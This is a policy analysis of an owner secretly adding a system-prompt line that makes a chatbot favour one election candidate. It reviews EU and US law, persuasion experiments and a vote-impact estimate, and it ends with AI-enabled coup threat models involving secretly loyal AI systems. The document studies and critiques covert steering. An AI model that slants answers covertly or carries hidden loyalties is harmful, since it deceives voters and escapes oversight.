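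METR's early work at Anthropic also has a different focus. A report it published in November examined how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. With the same access, METR could probably also check whether training had favoured particular people. Someone would have to extend its remit to cover whether the model treats the company's leaders, their businesses and their critics as it treats comparable people, and whether anyone has trained it to treat them differently.

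## What the law requires and what it protects

Outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them. A public authority may be able to demand more, but only if some law covers what the owner did.

Suppose that a week before a national election, a company's owner has an engineer add a line to the system prompt of the company's chatbot. The line instructs the chatbot to dwell on candidate A's experience and candidate B's legal troubles when users ask about the race. Everything the chatbot writes is true, and the company tells nobody about the change. An investigator would ask whether the company had to inform anyone, who can demand its records, what penalty it risks and whether anyone can act before the vote.

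### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind Grok and ChatGPT, to keep technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

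Most large developers have chosen to show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), but Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act, according to the Code's full text, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*.

The safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks, including "harmful manipulation". The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". The owner's line fits this definition rather well. The chapter also lists concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider, and its definition of insider threats includes senior management.

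The company would still have a good defence. A systemic risk under the Act must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a line favouring one candidate would work on a much weaker model. The company could also argue that the line is part of the chatbot, while these duties apply to the underlying model. The Code weakens this second argument a little, because it requires a description of how the model fits into the company's products and includes the system prompt among the things evaluators may need to see.

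Nobody has yet settled how the manipulation clause applies to elections. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) calls the wording abstract and asks for it to name concrete threats, beginning with personalised political advertisements, deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls. Those are mostly things that outsiders do with a model, so even these first examples would not cover the owner's line. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of signatories has been discussing which scenarios the clause should cover.

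The Code's timelines are also too long for this case. If the line counted as a serious incident because it infringed EU rules protecting fundamental rights, the company would have to report it within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. The owner knows on the first day, so the report would be due eight days after the vote. For most evaluations, at least 20 working days is appropriate under the Code.

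Two other parts of the Act offer less protection than they seem to. The first is a ban on AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the ban extends to techniques "that people are not consciously aware of". But the ban requires significant harm, and the recital, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers in particular to harm to physical or psychological health or financial interests. A voter who chose candidate A after reading true statements would struggle to show such harm.

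The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, although the duties for such systems don't apply yet. When they do, they may not cover a system secretly meant to influence elections, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a better fit because it explicitly covers elections. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on electoral processes. X is one of these platforms, so the owner's line would fall under the DSA if Grok counts as part of X.

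Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the Act covers Grok. She finds that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's own service or a system related to it. Yet none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. If a company decides which products its reports cover, it can leave out the one an investigator most wants to know about.

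The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January 2026. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says it will examine whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions and whether X should have sent a special report first. The notice lists illegal content such as sexualised images, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being, but doesn't mention elections. Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* reports that the Commission had asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts in September 2025, but those posts are not the focus of the new case. On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle described the investigation as still open, with the US administration pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less strictly.

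The special report is the closest thing in European law to a duty to announce the owner's line. X must submit one before it introduces functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks. The company would presumably argue that one sentence is not a function. The Commission could answer that a sentence that changes what millions of voters read has a larger effect than most new features. The Commission's decision on Grok may show how broadly it interprets this duty.

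Penalties under the DSA come slowly. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the breaches as a misleading "blue checkmark", a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. X then had 60 working days to say how it would change the checkmark and 90 to remedy the rest, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

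The Commission can secure evidence much faster. In January 2025, five weeks before a German election in which Musk was backing the far-right party AfD, the Commission asked X for documents on recent changes to its recommendation algorithms and ordered the company to preserve records of future changes. In January 2026 it told X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of the year. During an investigation it can carry out inspections and impose interim measures, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. In the week before the election, an order to preserve the prompt history would probably be the most useful step. The company could then no longer lawfully delete the evidence, although the order wouldn't correct any answers.

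The same rules apply to OpenAI from January 2027. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, after OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU. The new duties include a yearly outside audit, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess too. The dispute may matter less in an election week, because a chatbot usually has to search the web to answer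 a question about a current race. Vermeulen and Lemoine also point out that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks, which would give them more than the answers they can collect themselves.

### Federal and state law in the United States

Unlike the DSA, American law imposes no general duty to assess risks to elections. The best-known state laws on advanced AI deal with disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A slanted answer about a candidate falls well outside this definition.

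New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws with similar transparency measures. These laws could still help indirectly. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their own frameworks, so a company that promised in its framework to guard against hidden loyalties could be liable if it secretly broke that promise.

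Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern audits. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither text would have required a company to commission an audit for political slant, though AB 1405 could have made it easier to check an auditor's credentials.

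*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, comes closer than any other American text to describing the owner's line. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Their developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A hidden line favouring candidate A breaks this rule. Under guidance the White House budget office issued in December 2025, agencies start by asking for ordinary documents, such as an acceptable use policy, and may ask for more, including information about system prompts. But neither the order nor the guidance covers the consumer app that voters use, and the officials who would enforce them work for a president who may support candidate A.

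Under deception law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice of product. If the company had advertised its chatbot as neutral or as seeking only the truth, the hidden line would make that claim false. If it had promised nothing, it would be in a much stronger position, because the FTC would have to argue that people assume chatbots are impartial. The company could also call "truth-seeking" an opinion about its own product, because the term is vague.

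Campaign finance law has the shortest deadline. In the last weeks before a federal election, anyone who independently spends $1,000 or more on messages expressly urging people to vote for or against a candidate must report it within 24 hours. However, the owner's line stops short of "vote for A", and it is unclear how to price a sentence in a prompt. The company would probably also claim the exemption for news and commentary. If the owner had arranged the line with A's campaign, it might be an illegal corporate contribution, and the evidence to look for would be his messages to the campaign.

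If the engineer reports the line, the law gives her only limited protection. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of anything an employee reasonably believes to be illegal, and federal law protects staff of listed companies, now including SpaceX, who report securities fraud. If the line breaks no law, she may have no protection. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Code of Practice lists not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks only as one possible sign of a healthy company culture.

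No court can enforce the promises of outside audits and internal controls in the White House accord of September 2026.

| Rule | Must the company tell anyone before the vote? | Who can investigate | Maximum or usual penalty | What could happen within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, unless the AI Office asks | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A request for documents |
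| EU Digital Services Act | Perhaps the Commission, if the line is a critical change | Commission, with Ireland's media regulator | 6% of worldwide turnover | An order to preserve records |
| California SB 53 | No | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Very little |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | State attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Very little |
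| Federal "woke AI" order | Only for systems sold to agencies | The agency that bought the system | Loss of the contract, plus the cost of replacing the system | The agency could stop using it |
| FTC Act | No | FTC | An order, with fines if the company breaks it | An emergency court order, in theory |
| Federal campaign finance law | Perhaps, within 24 hours | Federal Election Commission | Civil fines; prosecution if deliberate | Very little, because the accused has 15 days to reply |

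### The owner's claim to free speech

If a state banned lines like the owner's, he would argue that the First Amendment protects his choice, and he would have strong precedents. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how social networks remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it compiles a feed under its own content rules, and that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

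A chatbot company may have an even stronger claim to protection than a social network, because its own system writes the words. The owner's line also expresses a definite political choice. Oddly, this gives a deliberate slant a better claim than one that emerged unintentionally from training.

The first argument against the owner is that an AI system's output may not be a person's speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asked whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to an AI tool. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Neither supports a general rule, and both fit the owner's line poorly because a person chose its message.

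A better argument concerns what users think they are getting. People know that a newspaper has an owner with opinions, but someone who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates treats it more like an adviser, and the law often requires advisers to disclose whose interests they serve. Concealment alone doesn't remove First Amendment protection, though. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. An AI system's owner could compare himself to her, but she had no customers paying her for impartial help, and the First Amendment doesn't protect lies told to sell a product.

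An American court would therefore probably strike down an outright ban on chatbots favouring a candidate, but would probably uphold a penalty for falsely advertising a chatbot as neutral. European legislators have more freedom to restrict political speech. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight.

### Laws that compel disclosure

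A legislature could instead let the owner favour candidate A but make him publish the line that tells the system to do so. This is legally uncertain, because the First Amendment also limits when the government can force someone to speak. Courts are most lenient when a law requires someone to disclose plain facts about a product, as on a food label.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows where that leniency may end. California had required social networks to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these reports probably compelled companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, and ordered the lower court to reconsider its refusal to block the reporting rules. California later agreed not to enforce them.

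xAI is now asking the same court to extend this protection to AI companies. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to train their systems. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, destroys trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague. It also claims that California is discriminating against its viewpoint.

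Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling "upholding" a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

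The result will depend largely on which test the judges choose. xAI wants strict scrutiny. Judge Bernal used an intermediate test, which asks whether the state has a valid interest in the information. California would prefer a more lenient test and says the summaries help consumers choose between products. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the summaries to an ingredient label. Rashkovich works for a group that filed a brief against xAI, so he is arguing for one side, but the comparison is reasonable for a summary of datasets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's support for the transparency law, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), is more notable because the institute exists to defend free speech.

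Transformer warns that a broad win for xAI could endanger nearly every disclosure law, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Such a win is possible but not the most likely outcome. The judges could rule for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness, which would do much less damage to other laws. They could also uphold the refusal because xAI has not yet proved enough.

Even a clear win for California wouldn't settle whether a state can make a company publish its system prompt. A prompt resembles an ingredient label in that it is an existing text about how a product works. But it can also contain editorial instructions, so a court might compare a publication requirement to forcing a newspaper to print its editor's memos. A law requiring the company to tell users the date its instructions on elections changed would be easier to defend, because it would reveal a fact and no opinion. If the law also required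 the owner's reasons, it would come closer to what the Ninth Circuit rejected in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

### When officials want different answers

The courts' suspicion of neutrality rules has a practical basis, since somebody has to decide which answers are neutral. Suppose state law requires chatbots to be fair to all candidates, and the governor supports candidate B. His attorney general could open an inquiry into every answer that mentions B's legal troubles, even if the answer is accurate and no owner ordered it. The company would save money by having the chatbot stop mentioning B's legal troubles.

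Something similar has happened without such a law. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might be consumer deception and demanded internal records. But the ranking was a matter of opinion, and his objection was mainly that the chatbots disagreed with him. An investigator who uses deception law against a real hidden instruction should expect others to use it against answers they dislike.

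The "woke AI" order puts pressure on suppliers through their contracts. Its rule against hidden partisan judgments is sensible, but the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology that models must not favour. A supplier that wants to keep a contract therefore has a reason to adjust answers on that subject first. It may then use the same model in its consumer app, since maintaining two would cost more. In Europe, a legal duty to reduce "negative effects" on elections could similarly lead a cautious company to remove lawful opinions, even if the Commission never asked it to.

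The Constitution forbids officials to coerce companies into suppressing speech, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). But this mainly protects those who are willing to sue. An owner who depends on government contracts, or shares the officials' politics, may comply gladly, and users would find it hard to sue in the owner's place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court ruled that social media users and two states could not sue because they had not adequately linked the platforms' decisions to government pressure. Chatbot users would have even less evidence, since they may not know that the answers changed.

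A law could reduce this danger by requiring records and notice of changes, without anyone having to judge whether the answers are fair. It could apply the same duty to officials, so that the company's change log included any request from a minister, governor or agency to alter political answers, with the official's name and the date. The owner could still favour candidate A, and the governor could still complain, but an investigator could find out what each had asked for.

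## Estimating how far a quiet change would move opinion

An owner's hidden line favouring candidate A could appear in a huge number of answers and still change few votes, since most voters never ask a chatbot about an election and many who do have already made up their minds. There seems to be no public measurement of the votes that a secret edit to a real chatbot has changed. An investigator can make a rough estimate by multiplying six numbers:

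votes changed = V × a × s × t × d × r

Here V is the number of voters, a is the share of them who ask any chatbot about the election, and s is the share of those people who use the altered system. Among these users of the altered system, t is the share whose questions touch on the subject of the edit, d is the share of that group whose choice changes, and r is the share of changed choices that last until they vote. An error in any one factor changes the estimate in proportion, so if the true s is a tenth of the assumed value, the estimate is ten times too high. Surveys give fairly good values for a and s, experiments give rough ones for d and r, and t is mostly guesswork.

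### How many people would see the altered answers

About 8% of American adults were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 people conducted from 12 to 18 October. That included 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults. Of the people using chatbots this way, 76% wanted facts, such as where candidates stood on the issues, but only 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

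*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a higher figure from a May 2026 poll by Change Research, which found that 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Pew's figure is probably better for this purpose because it counts what people were doing, not what they intended to do months later. But Pew finished its survey 16 days before the vote and would have missed anyone who first used a chatbot while filling out their ballot after that.

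Both figures also leave out many people who read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. A company that slanted those summaries could reach voters who had only searched for a candidate's name.

The February survey also helps to estimate s. It found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Since 49% of adults used any chatbot, about 16% of chatbot users sometimes used Grok and about 90% sometimes used ChatGPT. Those percentages overstate each system's share of the questions, because many people use several systems. The figures for all the systems in the survey, including 3% for Character.ai, add up to 116 percentage points, of which Grok accounts for 7% and ChatGPT for 38%.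 A reasonable value of s is therefore between 7% and 16% for Grok, and between 12% and 29% for Meta AI, assuming that people with political questions choose their chatbots in the same way as everyone else.

It's easy to apply such figures to the wrong group. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 42% of chatbot users search for information with them. In Pew's results, 42% of all adults and 86% of chatbot users do this.

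The best evidence on t for Grok comes from *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), which covers 169,137 exchanges in which someone tagged Grok in a public thread on X between March and May 2025. About 38% concerned politics, and users mostly wanted information or a check on a claim. The typical reply had 44 views and no likes, so a slanted reply would usually reach the person who asked and few others.

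In the same data, 76.8% of users had asked Grok only once. The true share is probably lower, because Bobek and colleagues worked from a sample of Grok's replies. If a sample includes one reply in ten, somebody who asked five questions will usually appear once or not at all. The data also cover only Grok's first months in public threads, and people may behave differently in private chats.

Even a political question may have nothing to do with the edit. An edit about a Senate race won't affect someone who asks about the school board, and many voters want help with local contests. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and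 filled it in within half an hour. An edit about a minor race would reach fewer people than one about the presidency, but those people would have less other information to weigh against it.

### When people don't know about the slant

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing an owner's quiet change. The researchers recruited 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, to discuss politics with GPT-3.5. Hidden text added to each participant's messages made the model liberal or conservative, or left it neutral. The researchers did not tell participants about any slant until afterwards.

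In one task, participants gave an opinion on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They used the chatbot much like a search engine, and about four in five began by asking what the subject was. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative model moved participants from both parties to the right. For Democrats, the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high as with the neutral model (regression coefficient 1.44; e^1.44 ≈ 4.2). The liberal model had no extra effect on those subjects, apparently because the neutral model had already moved people to the left.

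In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats moved about 8.5% of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved a similar amount the other way. The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as citizens' safety or fairness. The line about candidate A would also work by changing what the model emphasises.

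About 54% of participants with a slanted model recognised the slant, and their opinions moved about as much as those of participants who hadn't. The sample was too small to rule out that recognising the slant gave some protection. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that general distrust of chatbots protects voters from being swayed, since people can say they distrust a source and still use what it tells them. Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială* reports a survey for American political consultants in which only 1% of respondents trusted chatbots' answers to political questions, against 27% who trusted national news organisations.

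Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, and they used one old model with a heavy slant. An owner who wanted fewer than half of users to notice the slant would need a lighter one, which would presumably shift users' opinions less.

Writing assistants can also carry a hidden slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023), about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. An assistant that suggested text favouring one side changed what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards. Fisher and colleagues describe the wider research on such assistants as mixed, with some experiments finding an influence and others none.

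### When the chatbot argues openly

The largest experiments tested open persuasion, in which the chatbot argues for one side and makes no secret of it.

| Experiment | Slant | Participants | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden | 299 Americans | About 8.5% of a budget moved |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Open | 76,977 people in the UK | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement |
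| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Open | Roughly 6,000 people in the US, Canada and Poland | 2 to 3 points in stated vote in the US, 6 to 10 elsewhere |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Open | 6,923 people | 4.6 points more than elite human debaters |

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models. In each conversation, the model defended an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's position. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points.

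Many ordinary users read one answer and leave. The same study's result for participants who read a 200-word message from the model instead of having a conversation may be more relevant to them. Those messages moved people about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as a conversation (calculated from the published comparison).

The models were most persuasive when they gave many facts. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive, so an owner loses little influence by keeping every statement true. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training made more difference, and an owner decides how the company trains its models. Two releases of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different training, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

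Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked about votes as well as opinions in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. Participants talked to a model that supported one of two leading candidates, and they knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the 2024 American presidential race, the pro-Harris model raised the share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4 points.

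The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Canadians who talked to a model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than those whose model supported his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. The matching figure for Harris in the United States was 3.1 points. These figures compare models supporting opposite candidates, so they probably overstate what an owner gains by replacing a neutral answer with a slanted one. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre model to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on Canadians fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

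*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Grok 4.20, with human experts. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. This advantage came from writing more, and a model limited to about 50 words per message, at human typing speed, only matched debaters with extra coaching. Short chatbot replies may therefore persuade much less than the long ones in most of these experiments.

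The researchers also measured behaviour, and found that models raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. Giving money is closer to voting than answering a survey question is, though few people need persuading that the charity does good.

Much of the effect fades. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British study kept between 36% and 42% of the original change. In the election experiments, roughly a third remained after more than a month, according to Fabio Giglietto's summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. For someone who fills in a ballot during the conversation, as the Californian did, r is close to 100%. Someone who asks in September and votes in November may have forgotten most of the answer unless they ask again.

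### From survey answers to votes

The number of votes changed by a shift in attitudes depends on how many people are near the point where they would change their minds, and an average doesn't show that. A shift of nine points on an attitude scale therefore doesn't mean that nine voters in a hundred changed sides. Suppose 100 people rate their support for candidate A at 20 out of 100 and a chatbot raises each rating to 30. The average rises by ten points, but all 100 still prefer candidate B. If they had started at 45 and moved to 55, all of them might have switched.

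Opinions on policy are also easier to change than votes. A person who comes to support higher tariffs may still choose a candidate because of abortion or party loyalty. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model. Lin and colleagues found a change of only about two points in votes for Harris or Trump, whom most Americans already knew well. Their American figures are therefore the better guide to d in a national race.

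The formula counts only people who change their choice, so it misses changes in turnout. In the American experiment, each model also raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points among its own candidate's supporters. An owner could gain votes this way without persuading anyone to switch.

Most participants in these experiments were paid, and they may have given the conversation more attention than ordinary users would. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their 2025 results, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot. Nobody in the experiments argued against the chatbot, whereas voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, opponents and the news. Some participants may also have reported a change of opinion because they guessed the researchers wanted one.

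Other differences could make ordinary users easier to influence. They have no warning that the system favours a side, and some ask because they haven't decided. They may also return many times before an election. Nobody has measured whether these differences outweigh the others, so a value of d from an experiment could be too high or too low.

### A worked estimate

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that 100 million people vote and 8% of them ask a chatbot about the election, which is 8 million people. If 10% of those use the altered system, it reaches 800,000. Suppose that all of them ask about the race in question, that 2% change their choice, and that half of those changes last. The result is 8,000 votes:

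100,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.10 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 8,000

The 10% is a plausible value for Grok. The 2% comes from the American presidential experiment, so it may be too high for a hidden slant that has to stay subtle. Assuming that half of the changes last is slightly generous for a conversation a month before the vote and too cautious for one on the day of the vote.

| | Small case | Middle case | Large case |
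|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Ask a chatbot about the election | 3% | 8% | 30% |
| Use the altered system | 7% | 10% | 60% |
| Ask about the affected race | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Change their choice | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of changes that last | One-third | Half | Half |
| Votes changed | 350 | 8,000 | 180,000 |

In the large case, chatbots become an ordinary way to follow an election and one system dominates, as ChatGPT nearly does now. This case gives 22.5 times as many votes as the middle case, entirely because of greater reach. The small case counts only people who want voting suggestions and assumes a weaker effect. The range is wide, from 350 to 180,000 votes, because small disagreements about several factors multiply.

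A voter who switches from B to A changes the margin by two votes, while someone who votes for A instead of staying at home changes it by one. The middle case could therefore move the margin by as many as 16,000 votes, which would matter only in a very close race. A rival system could cancel some of the effect, since Convovo found that Grok and GPT favoured opposite parties.

The factors aren't independent either. People who ask for voting suggestions are probably less decided than those who only check facts, so a smaller audience may contain a larger share of persuadable voters. An investigator studying a particular race should replace the national figures with local ones wherever possible, starting with the number of people who asked the altered system about it. The company's records would give a far better count of these people than any survey.

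### How this compares with television, search and social feeds

Fox News is the best-known comparison for an owner's influence on votes. The channel reached some American towns before others, and Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how those towns voted. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the national effect at about 200,000 votes. That is close to the large case above, but the effect came from an openly conservative channel that people could watch for hours every day.

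Fisher and colleagues quote an estimate from this research that Fox persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. The published paper gives a range of 3% to 28%, depending on how one counts the audience. The worked estimate's 2% is below that range, which seems reasonable for a few conversations compared with years of television.

Search rankings are more like a quiet change, because users can't easily see that someone has reordered the results. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) tested what they called the search engine manipulation effect by giving undecided voters in the United States and India search results that favoured one candidate. Support for that candidate rose by 20% or more, and many people didn't notice the slant. The increase is relative, so a 20% rise would take a candidate from 50 supporters to 60. The participants were all undecided, used a mock search engine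 and gave their choices immediately, so the result is weak evidence of how many votes would change in a whole electorate.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares leading models with real campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative. However, a chatbot's owner can usually reach only people who ask it a question, whereas a campaign can show advertisements to people who didn't ask for them.

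The closest test of an owner's influence in ordinary use was run on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users in 2023 to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in some of their views, including which issues they considered most important, but the party they identified with didn't change. Moving users off the algorithmic feed didn't have the opposite effect, probably because they still followed the conservative activists it had shown them. The experiment couldn't show whether Musk had ordered the ranking to favour anyone, but it is better evidence about everyday influence than a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot, because people used their own accounts for weeks.

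## How serious the risk is

An owner who secretly swayed a few thousand voters would do serious wrong, but the country would still hold another election. Some researchers think that control over AI systems could eventually let one person take over a government. Others expect slower harm to public knowledge, and others think people exaggerate the danger. Much of the disagreement is about AI systems more capable than today's, so looking at Grok's history can settle only part of it.

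### The case for catastrophe

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. AI Futures Project drew on their report for a scenario about an invented company, OpenBrain, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts parts of the reasoning. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Dependence: people and institutions come to rely on a few AI systems, or on one.
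2. Subtlety: those systems become able to steer people without anyone noticing.
3. Sole command: an owner can order the steering alone.
4. Extension: the same control covers what AI systems do in government, the armed forces and AI development, as well as the answers they give.
5. Failed checks: auditors, rivals and officials don't find out until the owner is too powerful to remove.

If all five held, an owner could gain lasting control of a country, perhaps without anyone recognising a coup.

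Davidson and colleagues give most weight to the risk that AI could let one person rule without other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, a leader would no longer need these people. He might openly make an institution's AI systems loyal to himself, train them to be secretly loyal, or keep the most capable systems for his own use. Davidson and colleagues add that small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stood aside, so a plotter wouldn't need to control every weapon.

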